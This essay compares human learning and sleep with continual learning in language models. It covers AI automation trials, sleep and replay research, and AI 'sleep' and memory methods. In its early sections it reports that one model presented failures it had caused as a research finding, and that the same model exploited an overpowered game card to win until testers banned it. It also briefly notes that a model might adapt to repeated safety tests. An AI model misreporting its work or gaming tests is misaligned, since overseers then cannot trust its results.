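Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, have tested models on their own jobs. They gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those newer models did not meet the standard either.

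Epoch was actively trying to automate its work, so slow adoption can't explain these results. Patel is right in this case that the models themselves fell short. But one of the most striking failures had little to do with memory. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had set the budget during the same task, so it didn't need memory of an earlier job to catch the mistake. It failed to check its own work, which is the first weakness on Greenblatt's list. Lasting memory could even have made things worse, because Astra might have carried the false finding into its next experiment.

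Another failure is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. The model still had the examples available but failed to pick up what they had in common. However, the designer has probably heard colleagues object to crowded charts, and months of such objections might have taught the model something too.

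Models have also improved at Epoch's work without learning from it. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task the researcher Anson Ho took from his own job. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test and Epoch partly automated it. The improvement came from new releases, which fits Amodei's view better than Patel's.

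Freelance work makes it easier to separate memory from other causes, because a freelancer often starts a project knowing nothing about the client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

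Forgetting what a client said last month can't explain most of the remaining 84%. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the earlier failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A lack of learning may be to blame in a broader sense, since freelancers have years of practice in their trade, but developers can supply that kind of practice by training a model before release.

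Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam are less informative, because we can't tell from a total score why an agent failed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He finds the remaining gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His definition leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve dealing with people and the physical world, and a better memory would not be enough for an AI to do those jobs.

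### Practice at a board game

A more direct way to test Patel's claim is to give an agent the same job many times and see whether it improves. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) did this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that takes a person two to four hours. The models had the rulebook, could take notes and played up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so they could experiment in the earlier ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve and scored far below an experienced human player, who got 20 out of 21.

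Poor memory was only part of the problem. In this game, each point of "fatigue" removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives before dealing with the threats around them. They also experimented very little. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, so it gathered little experience worth writing down.

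Epoch AI also gave the models all the advice one experienced player could think of. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 points, although a later guide with more specific instructions helped more. The models lacked useful lessons, but they also played badly when given them.

Newer models have surpassed these results. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*, Ou has since found that three models, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, got much better over ten games, which no earlier model had done. This supports Lambert's prediction that systems built around frozen models would come to learn from experience.

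Ten games would take a person 20 to 40 hours, or roughly a working week. Patel would give a video editor six months, and none of these tests keeps an agent in one job for that long. The game also gives a score out of 21 after every attempt, while a video editor may have only a passing remark from the boss and some viewing figures a week later to judge whether a cut worked.

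## How do people learn within a day, and what does sleep add?

Suppose a boss tells a video editor on Monday morning never to open a clip on somebody laughing. The editor applies this to the next clip, still remembers it on Friday, and three years later may dislike such openings without knowing why. The memory depends on different changes in the brain at each stage, and sleep matters more for some than for others.

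### The first few seconds

While the boss is speaking, the editor holds the remark in working memory, which keeps a little information available for a few seconds, or longer if the person keeps repeating it. In the 1970s, researchers linked this ability to neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that keep firing after a cue has disappeared. According to *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024), later studies found that many of these neurons fire differently depending on which cue the animal is remembering. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) notes that errors are more likely on trials in which this firing weakens.

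Sometimes a memory survives after the neurons stop firing. One explanation is that the memory is held by temporarily stronger synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A synapse's strength determines how much the first neuron affects the second, so it is the brain's nearest equivalent to a weight. Just after a neuron fires, leftover calcium briefly makes its next signals stronger. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* simulates a memory stored this way, in which later activity can bring the pattern back even after the neurons go quiet.

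Neither mechanism requires a lasting change. If the phone rings and the editor stops thinking about the remark, any memory of it an hour later must come from another source.

### Minutes and hours in the hippocampus

That source is mainly the hippocampus, which H.M. largely lost. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes how it might store an event. The boss's voice, the room and the meaning of the words each produce activity in different parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of this activity, and the synapses between the neurons that fire there become stronger. Later, part of the pattern can reactivate the rest. When the editor sees a clip that opens with a laugh, the hippocampus completes the pattern, and its connections back to the cortex recreate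 the remark.

Very few neurons take part in each pattern, which keeps similar memories apart. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland estimate that an event activates only 0.5% to 1% of the neurons in the dentate gyrus, one of the first parts of the hippocampus to receive the signal. A rat has about a million of these neurons. If two events each activate a random 1%, or 10,000 neurons, they will have only about 100 in common, so storing the second event barely disturbs the memory of the first.

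Electrically stimulating a nerve pathway can produce a lasting increase in synaptic strength, called long-term potentiation. In the hippocampus, this normally requires the neurons on both sides of the synapse to be active at nearly the same time, and the increase can last for days or weeks. McClelland and colleagues say only that long-term potentiation "may be" the laboratory version of what happens in ordinary learning. They also say that some memories need several repetitions. Other memories need only one experience. In an example from Kumaran and colleagues, an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole should learn to avoid the place without meeting the lion again.

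### Why one learning system is not enough

The hippocampus can store an event at once, while the cortex learns more slowly. According to McClelland and colleagues' complementary learning systems theory, this is because the brain needs both a fast learner for particular events and a slow learner for what many events have in common.

A slow learner is better at finding general patterns because no single experience can mislead it very far. Suppose a child keeps an estimate *w* of the chance that a dog is friendly and updates it after each dog by

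*w* ← *w* + ε(*x* − *w*)

where *x* is 1 for a friendly dog and 0 for an aggressive one, and ε is the size of the step. If the estimate is 0.95 and the next dog is aggressive, a step size of 0.5 cuts the estimate to 0.475, while a step size of 0.01 cuts it to about 0.94. If most dogs really are friendly, the second figure is much closer to the truth. But a child who learned only in this way would hardly remember the aggressive dog, and that memory is useful too.

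The other reason for slow learning is catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on facts about living things, such as that canaries can fly and salmon can swim, and it came to represent similar things in similar ways. When they mixed in the new fact that a sparrow is a bird, the network also correctly inferred what sparrows share with canaries and robins. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent even plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they interleaved penguins with the old examples, it learned more slowly but hardly damaged what it already knew.

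People can usually learn new things in a block without such losses. In a classic experiment, participants memorised word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". After learning the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A network given a similar task forgot virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

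If the cortex gave each memory its own neurons, as the hippocampus does, it would forget less, but it would lose the overlap between its representations of birds that lets it draw conclusions about the sparrow. The theory therefore gives the two jobs to separate systems. The hippocampus stores the memory of the penguin immediately, then reactivates it many times, interleaved with other memories and new experience. Each reactivation, or replay, changes the synapses in the cortex a little.

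Replay also doesn't have to match how often things happen. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus replays surprising, rewarding or frightening events more than ordinary ones. If it replayed the memory of the aggressive dog 20 times, the child's slow estimate would fall from 0.95 to about 0.78. They also suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may be this process out of control. It is still unclear which older memories the brain interleaves with a new one.

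### Years in the cortex

The main evidence that memories come to depend less on the hippocampus is that damage to it affects recent memories more than old ones. McClelland and colleagues report that in some severe cases, patients have lost memories going back 15 years or more but kept their oldest ones. The period is shorter in animals. Monkeys that lost the hippocampus and nearby tissue had trouble remembering things they had learned two or four weeks before the operation, but not older things. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance, while later damage did much less harm.

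The rats that lost their hippocampus later did better than those that lost it at once, so something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger in the meantime. This helps to rule out a simpler explanation, in which the brain makes two copies of a memory at the start, one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and one in the cortex that fades slowly. In that case, the rats with later damage should have done no better, because their copy in the cortex would only have had longer to fade.

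Some parts of a memory may never make this move. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a rival view, multiple trace theory, in which some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. *To update or to create?* (2024) suggests that the hippocampus may keep supporting the fine detail of an event, such as colours and sounds, while the gist becomes part of general knowledge. Knowledge that the editor dislikes laughing openings could then survive damage to the hippocampus, though a vivid memory of Monday's conversation might not.

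### Replay in sleeping rats

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) looked for replay by recording from the hippocampus of three rats, using electrodes that recorded 49, 74 and 69 neurons at once. Many of these were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Each rat slept, searched for food in a box or on a track, and slept again. The researchers analysed about 20 minutes of each period.

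For every pair of cells, they measured how often both fired within a tenth of a second of each other. Cells with preferred spots close together fired together while the rat was running. In the sleep that followed, these pairs also fired together more than they had in the sleep before the run. Pairs with spots far apart showed no such increase. The first sleep served as a control, showing that the pairs with nearby spots had not simply been firing together all along.

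The effect was strongest during ripples, brief bursts in which many neurons fire almost at once. It faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, so only about 5% of it would be left after 36 minutes. The time constant is a rough estimate, since Wilson and McNaughton got it by fitting a curve to three points. They did not test whether the effect improved the rats' memory.

Kumaran and colleagues cite several later experiments in which disrupting ripples in rats impaired lasting memory. In another, researchers used light to switch off the relevant signals in mice that had learned to fear a place, with a similar result. Replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so ten seconds of running takes half a second to replay, and many repetitions can fit into one night. The hippocampus can also join parts of different routes into a shortcut the rat has never taken, and it is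 more likely to replay routes that led to a reward.

### The smell of roses

People's memories also seem to benefit from reactivation during sleep. Rasch, Büchel and colleagues (2007), in *Odor cues during slow-wave sleep prompt declarative memory consolidation*, used a smell to trigger it. According to NEJM Clinician, 18 volunteers learned the positions of matching cards and practised finger-tapping sequences while smelling roses. CBS News' *Scent Strategy for Improving Memory* reports a total of 74 participants, all healthy and aged 20 to 30.

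Some of them smelled roses again that night during slow-wave sleep, a deep stage in which large, slow waves pass through the cortex. The next day they remembered the positions of 97% of the card pairs, compared with 85% for people who had not smelled roses at both times, as Alzforum's *Smell You Later* reports. The smell helped only if the sleepers had also smelled it while learning, so roses do not simply improve sleep. It did not help during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or while they were awake. It also had no effect on the finger-tapping, which does not depend on the hippocampus. Brain scans showed that the smell activated the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep.

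Jan Born, the senior researcher, told Alzforum that the experiment showed reactivation to be "really necessary" for consolidation during sleep, but the design does not support so strong a claim. The researchers induced additional reactivation and memory improved, which shows that reactivation can help. Showing that it is necessary requires preventing it, as the experiments on ripples did in rodents.

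Researchers now call this technique targeted memory reactivation and use sounds as well as smells. *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep* (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024) describes rapid growth in studies of it over the previous decade. In *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles*, Abdellahi, Rakowska and colleagues (2026) gave cues to 48 sleepers who had practised a reaction-time task. They used a program trained to recognise patterns of brain activity and detected reactivation of the task after the cues. The reactivation ran faster than the original experience, as in rats, and they linked it to spindles, which are short bursts of faster brain waves during sleep.

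### How much does a night's sleep help?

The average benefit of sleep after learning is modest. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments from five decades in which people went without sleep for at least one full night. Missing a night's sleep after learning lowered average memory scores by 0.277 times the typical spread of scores within a group, a measure called Hedges' *g*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who slept would do better than about 61% of those who did not, compared with 50% if sleep made no difference.

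Missing sleep before learning did more than twice as much harm, with a *g* of 0.621, or about 73% on the same scale. Part of sleep's benefit for memory may therefore be that it prepares the brain to learn the next day. Tired people also pay less attention, which would hurt their learning even if sleep had no special role in memory.

The figure for sleep after learning raises similar problems. The harm was larger when people took the test straight after the sleepless night than when they caught up on sleep first, so tiredness during the test may explain some of it. Newbury and colleagues also found signs that studies with small or null effects had gone unpublished, so the true figures may be lower. The harm was also greater for skills than for facts and events, which is surprising if sleep helps memory mainly through replay in the hippocampus.

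Crowley, Alderman and colleagues combined 39 reports with 1,234 participants and found that sleeping 3 to 6.5 hours instead of 7 to 11 also reduced memory formation, with an effect size of *g* = 0.29. They found no evidence of publication bias.

Even if sleep does benefit memory, that might be only because a sleeper isn't learning anything new that could interfere with existing memories. A well-known study seemed to show that sleep also makes memories resistant to interference after waking. The effect was very large (*d* = 3.07, on a scale similar to *g*), which would put the average sleeper ahead of 99.9% of those who stayed awake. *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* (2023) repeated the design with more people, partly because effects of this size seemed implausibly large, and describes earlier research on whether sleep protects memories from interference as inconclusive.

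Attempts to improve sleep have also had mixed results. Some researchers play short bursts of noise to strengthen the slow waves, without linking the sounds to any particular memory. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* (Harlow, Jané and colleagues, 2023) combined tests of how this method affected 206 people's overnight memory for word pairs. The estimated benefit fell steadily from *d* = 0.99 in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021, when the noise appeared to make memory worse. This is a reason to be cautious about dramatic results from small sleep studies, including the one with roses. It casts less doubt on the recordings of replay in rodents, which do not depend on this method.

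### Does sleep weaken synapses?

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that the main function of sleep is to weaken synapses. They call sleep "the price of plasticity", as quoted in *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*. Their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis starts from the observation that learning while awake strengthens more synapses than it weakens. Stronger synapses use more energy and take up more space, and a brain whose synapses were all near maximum strength could learn little more. On this view, sleep brings total synaptic strength back down.

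Weakening synapses during sleep could improve memory by making the synapses that store a memory stand out more from the rest. Suppose the synapses that store the boss's remark have a strength of 8, while some that grew stronger by chance the same day have a strength of 2. Cutting both by a quarter leaves 6 and 1.5, so the remark stands out no more than before, unless synapses as weak as 1.5 have no effect. If sleep instead weakens synapses selectively, to 7 and 1 for instance, the remark stands out more. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* models a selective process, in which activity during sleep determines which synapses weaken most. It argues that this can consolidate memories, extract their gist and fit them in with older ones, without having to strengthen them further or move them to the cortex.

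There is direct evidence of net weakening. *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity* (2022) reports that synapses from the cortex and hippocampus of rats contain more of a receptor associated with strong connections after time awake than after sleep. The hypothesis would also explain why losing sleep before learning does so much harm. But some synapses could still grow stronger during sleep while the average falls.

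*Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, a 2012 critique by Frank, treats the hypothesis as a version of synaptic scaling, a process in which a neuron strengthens or weakens all its synapses together. *Time to Be SHY?* replies that the hypothesis is about the overall reduction in synaptic strength, and that scaling is only one way this might happen. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to distinguish from its rival, because if sleep weakens some synapses more than others depending on their activity, replay could protect the important ones. The remaining disagreement is about whether sleep also strengthens new connections in the cortex, which measurements of average synaptic strength cannot settle.

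### Knowledge that fits

A 2007 experiment, which Kumaran and colleagues discuss, showed that new knowledge can become established in the cortex in two days, whereas the original theory implied that this always takes a long time. Rats spent several weeks learning where in an arena to find six flavours of food. A rat that tasted banana in the start box, for example, had to go to where more banana-flavoured food was buried. Once they had learned the six places, the rats could learn where to find two new flavours from a single experience of each.

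The rats still needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but they remembered the pairs after researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. Rats that met new flavours in an unfamiliar arena learned much more slowly, so general practice at the task does not explain the result. The rats seem to have built a framework, or schema, for the first arena and fitted the new pairs into it.

Critics proposed that the cortex had stored the new pairs in its own synapses from the start and then stabilised them, so nothing had moved out of the hippocampus. *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008) rejected this reading and set out experiments that could decide between the two explanations. On either account, the cortex must have changed within two days. A follow-up, *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), found that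 when rats learned new pairs, part of their frontal cortex switched on genes that neurons use when their synapses change. These genes were more active 80 minutes after the rats met new pairs in the familiar arena than after they met new pairs in an unfamiliar one. Drugs that targeted the same area prevented the learning.

The theory's supporters revised it in response. In their earlier simulation, they had trained a network on penguins, which contradict what it had learned about birds. When they trained it on a new bird that could fly, it learned quickly and without damaging its other knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues now say that the speed of learning in the cortex depends on prior knowledge. They also point out that two days, or even 80 minutes, leaves time for many replays.

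People likewise remember new material better when it fits a framework they already have. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* (2026) lists studies that found this for faces and places, film clips, and facts from a person's field of study. An experienced editor would probably absorb the remark about laughing openings faster than a beginner.

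A single night often changes how people use new words or connect separate facts. Some researchers see this as a sign that the memories have already moved to the cortex. Kumaran and colleagues think it more likely that replay has made the memories in the hippocampus stronger and easier to reach. On their account, one night is only a small part of a process that can take years.

### What changes while people are awake

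Working memory roughly fits the argument that people, like AI models in use, don't change their "weights" while awake and do all their lasting learning at night. A person can repeat a phone number, dial it and forget it with no lasting change in the brain. Brief changes in synapses may help hold the number in mind, but they fade within seconds.

Learning over minutes and hours changes the brain before sleep. If the editor works on something else all morning and recalls the remark at lunch, the brain must have kept a trace of it in the meantime, and the evidence points to synapses in the hippocampus. Wilson and McNaughton's rat study also shows that waking experience leaves a trace, because otherwise the sleeping brain would have had no pattern to replay. Complementary learning systems theory adds the assumption that every experience also changes the cortex slightly at the time. Tononi and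 Cirelli disagree with the replay account of sleep, but their hypothesis depends even more on changes during the day, because they propose that sleep corrects for those changes.

Replay also happens during waking hours. Rats replay recent routes when they pause or rest, and *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn't work* (2024) cites several studies that found replay during waking rest. The paper found that cueing memories in people who were awake did not improve them, which agrees with the result for roses. Rest without cues may be more useful, since *Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025) reports that a growing number of studies find better memory in people who sit quietly for a while after learning.

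The sleep-deprivation experiments are further evidence that some lasting learning happens without sleep. People who stayed awake all night after learning remembered only somewhat less than people who slept, which would be hard to explain if lasting changes in the brain began only during sleep.

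## Does the human pattern of learning and sleep fit language models?

The strongest form of the comparison between people and language models is that both have a fast way of learning and a slow one. Brains change all day, unlike a frozen model, but the comparison does not depend on their staying fixed. The video editor's hippocampus stores the boss's remark at once without disturbing what the cortex has learned over years of work, and sleep later helps to fit the remark into that older knowledge. A language model can similarly take in the remark through its context while its weights stay the same, and its developers can train such lessons into the weights later. Complementary learning systems theory holds that a learner needs both a fast system and a slow one. If that is right, freezing the weights during use is good design, and a model with a large context and regular retraining already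 learns much as people do.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes will be enough for most jobs. This argument does not depend on a resemblance to human learning and sleep, since a system can do a job without doing it the way a person does. The resemblance has to be checked one feature at a time.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

A context window can certainly hold a person's day of conversation. Patel estimates that people take in 2,000 words an hour, or about 32,000 in a 16-hour waking day. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which is more than three weeks of conversation, word for word. An agent that reads code all day will fill its window much sooner.

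The hippocampus stores a memory by changing synapses, whereas a language model uses the information in its context without changing its weights. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Dherin and colleagues showed that a context affects a layer much as a temporary change to the layer's weights would. If a model could keep its key-value cache for years and retrieve information from it as well as the hippocampus recalls a whole memory from part of it, it would hardly matter that the information was outside the weights.

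Stephanie Chan (2026) points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model discards what it learned in context after every use. A memory in the hippocampus lasts long enough for many nights of replay. A context is therefore closer to a very large working memory, and saved notes are a better match for the hippocampus. Chan still considers text files and databases crude compared with the brain's ways of storing and retrieving memories.

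*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues against drawing a sharp line between context and weights. Synapses change over timescales ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for events can span less than a minute or many years. The essay suggests that AI systems may need several kinds of learning that overlap at every timescale.

People and AI systems also differ in how they select what to keep. The hippocampus seems to replay surprising, rewarding and frightening events more than others, so what mattered to a person affects what that person remembers. In an AI system, the model may select which notes to save, but developers choose the training data to suit millions of users. They are unlikely to include a detail that matters to one user, such as a boss's dislike of laughter in openings.

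The comparison fails most seriously over whose experience the learner consolidates. A sleeping brain replays the person's own day, but a deployed model's sessions do not normally change its weights. After some months, a model trained on more text replaces it. Even if the developers include some of a user's conversations in the new model's training data, they mix them with everyone else's, and every user gets the same model. A company could publish its style guide online and hope that it ends up in next year's training data, but this only works for lessons that people can write down and are willing to make public.

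People sleep every night, while new versions of language models arrive every few months. This difference is less important than it looks, because the cortex can take years to absorb a memory, and the hippocampus keeps the memory in the meantime. An AI system that trained only once a year could still follow the human pattern if it kept a good record of its experience that year and trained on it.

If language models were trained more often, they would also have to be tested for safety more often, whereas people learn every day without such tests. Chan asks what would happen if every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute. Current safety tests are too expensive to run continually, and a model that keeps learning might adapt to a test that is repeated many times.

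### Models that "sleep" when their context fills

Several research groups have tried to add the missing step, in which a system turns its own recent experience into something more lasting. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built models that stop when the context window is full, go over its contents several times, and then delete them.

These models alternate ordinary attention layers with layers that keep a table of "fast weights", *S*. For each token, such a layer updates its table by

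*S* ← α*S* + β · *v* · *k*ᵀ

where *k* and *v* are the token's key and value, α sets how much of the old table to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the new entry. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that *S* starts at zero, β is close to 1, *k* is (1, 0) and *v* is (3, 5). The table becomes approximately

*S* = [3 0; 5 0]

A later query of (1, 0) returns (3, 5), even though the model no longer has the original text. The table never grows, so new entries gradually blur the old ones.

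A model that reads a text once may store it without working out what follows from it. Lee and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones, losing each string before it read the next. It then had to give the first digit that each string would have after 32 rounds of a fixed rule. It could not write out any reasoning before answering, so it had to do the calculation for each string before losing it. After training on nearly five billion tokens, a model that went over each string once got all four digits right in about 10% of puzzles, which is close to guessing. With two passes the figure was about 20%, and with three or four it was above 30%.

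The extra passes also helped with arithmetic word problems that were too long for the window. For one existing model with 1.4 billion weights, four passes instead of one raised accuracy from 41.9% to 61.5% on six-step problems and from 21.0% to 27.2% on eight-step problems. With the window cut to 512 tokens, extra passes raised accuracy even on two-step problems, from 59.6% to 90.5%. Two-step problems need little reasoning, so the passes must also have helped the model pick out and keep the relevant text.

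However, the fast weights reset to zero with every new text, and the weights from the original training don't change during this sleep, so the model loses what it learned from one text when it starts the next. The ban on written reasoning may also exaggerate the need for the extra passes, since a commercial model could write down its conclusions before the harness deleted the text.

In November, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, applied the idea to ordinary transformers with up to 1.2 billion weights. These models keep their whole context and use sleep to improve the key-value cache. After every 256 tokens, the model goes over those tokens again and produces revised keys and values. A learned gate, α, then decides how much of each old entry to keep:

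new entry = (1 − α) × revised entry + α × old entry

During the extra passes, a token can draw on later tokens in the same stretch of text, which normal reading does not allow. The end of a paragraph can therefore change how the model has stored the beginning.

On computer code from projects begun after the training data was collected, a model with one extra pass needed about 7,600 tokens of context to predict the next token as well as an ordinary model did with 16,000, a ratio of 2.10. A model with three extra passes needed about 6,700, a ratio of 2.39. Both models with extra passes also learned faster from examples, including on a version of the "foo" and "bar" task that Gao and Gao studied.

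This is a gain in sample efficiency, but training took about two or four times as much computing. Lee and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of text, not with the same amount of computing, so a larger ordinary model might close some of the gap, though it would also need more computing to run. The time before the first word of an answer rose in proportion to the number of passes, but after that the model wrote only 2.6% to 7.6% more slowly. The models that slept also did slightly worse at the start of a text, before their first sleep, which suggests that they had come to rely more on context and less on knowledge in their weights.

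A pause every 256 tokens, which is less than a page, is more like rereading a paragraph than a night's sleep. The pause improves only the cache, so the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

### Writing passages into the weights

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SCoL, a system that changes the model's own weights. It used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights in 28 layers. The model reads a passage and lists up to ten layers to update. The software trains a small adapter in those layers, using statements that another model has derived from the passage, and merges the adapter into the weights. The updated model then selects layers for the next passage.

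The model learns to choose by reinforcement learning. During this training it proposes ten lists for each passage, and the software tries them all and scores each one by

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

With λ set to 1, an update that gets 40% of the new questions right but loses 10 points on the earlier passages scores 0.30. One that gets 35% right and loses 2 points scores 0.33, so training favors the second.

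The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly over a series of 100 encyclopedia passages. The model had to answer without seeing the passage.

| Method | Just after each passage | After all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL (an earlier self-training method) | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL with no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
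| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL, and the penalty for forgetting clearly helped. But after studying all 100 passages, the model answered fewer questions about them correctly than it had before reading any (top row). Its choice of which layers to update helped it learn each passage but made little difference to what it retained, since always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much.

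One likely reason is that SCoL does not train on old passages again alongside new ones, although it uses the old ones to score updates during reinforcement learning. In complementary learning systems theory, the main purpose of replay is to mix old and new memories in this way, which is supposed to keep new learning from overwriting old knowledge. SCoL therefore includes the theory's transfer from fast memory to slow memory but lacks this safeguard.

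SCoL did better on long documents, which it read in segments of 2,048 tokens. Afterward it answered 42.3% of questions correctly without the text, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole text in its context. On documents twice as long, the figures were 37.0% and 35.5%. The tests used only 40 shorter documents and 20 longer ones, so these margins are too small to show that storing a document in the weights works better than keeping it in context. The results do suggest that a weight update can preserve about as much of a document as this model could use from its context.

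Larger models may forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that the changes made by training on different tasks tend to overlap less in wide networks. It adds that developers already train models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the last. This is a good reason not to judge the whole approach by a model of SCoL's size. But those stages use huge amounts of varied data, while one user's day produces a small, narrow set of lessons, the kind of update Lin and colleagues consider especially harmful.

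According to the essay, getting old knowledge to help with new learning is a harder problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying that benefit into later tasks.

### Dreaming about notes

Companies already sell something they compare to sleep. In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" to its service for running AI agents, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and saved memories, looks for patterns, and tidies the memories for later use.

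Dreaming doesn't change the model's weights. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to the service, it takes the existing notes and the transcripts of past sessions and produces a new set of notes. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, and records recurring mistakes. For instance, if an accounts agent had misread Brandt's dates in three sessions, dreaming could turn the three corrections into one clear rule. It leaves the original notes unchanged, so a developer can go back to them if the new version is worse.

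When an agent dreams by tidying its notes, the effect resembles that of a single night's sleep, which Kumaran and colleagues think mostly makes memories in the hippocampus stronger and easier to reach. Over a thousand nights, however, a person's cortex also changes, whereas repeated dreaming improves the agent's notes without changing its weights.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose adding the remaining step. Their design combines a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and past experiences. While the agent is working, its weights stay fixed, and it learns by saving experiences to long-term memory and bringing them back into working memory when they are relevant. When the agent is idle and has gathered enough experience, it trains the core model by replaying stored memories.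 It also compresses the memories and discards some.

This training is meant to improve the agent's general abilities, not to make the core model memorise everything. The rule about Brandt could stay in long-term memory. After handling hundreds of suppliers, the agent might train its core model to notice when a date is ambiguous and check it against earlier invoices. The stored memories would also be the agent's own, so this design would strengthen the comparison with people at its weakest point.

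Dorovatas and colleagues want both kinds of learning because, if the core model never changes, the notes either grow without limit or lose important details when the system compresses them. If the system instead stores its memories in a second neural network and keeps training it, that network can suffer catastrophic forgetting in place of the core model.

Their paper is a proposal without experiments. It suggests limiting forgetting by training the core model rarely and carefully, but leaves open how an agent should decide what to replay and when. O'Neill and colleagues found heavy forgetting after only twenty updates, so training less often would help only if each session also caused less forgetting. Replay from a long-term memory might achieve this, but someone has to build and test the system.

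### Spaced practice within a context

People remember material better when they space out their practice than when they do it all at once. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in models with fixed weights. The researchers used Markov chains, made-up systems that jump between four or eight states with fixed probabilities. From state A, for example, a system might go to C 70% of the time and to B 30%. The model sees a long run of jumps in its context and has to work out the probabilities. The researchers generated the chains at random, so the model could not know them from training.

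In massed practice, the model received 500 steps of the target chain in a row. In spaced practice, it received five blocks of 100 steps with other chains in between. It then received up to 700 steps of another chain before a test on the target. Spaced practice led to better retention, and gaps of 100 to 400 steps worked best. People also do best with intermediate gaps.

With spaced practice, Llama 3 hardly forgot. On the eight-state chains, it scored 0.784 straight after practice and 0.792 after 600 steps of distraction, on a scale where 0 is no better than treating every jump as equally likely and 1 is perfect. The score of a small network that learned by ordinary weight updates fell from 0.577 to 0.448. The networks with changing weights were tiny models built for the experiment, so this does not show that context works better than weight updates in language models.

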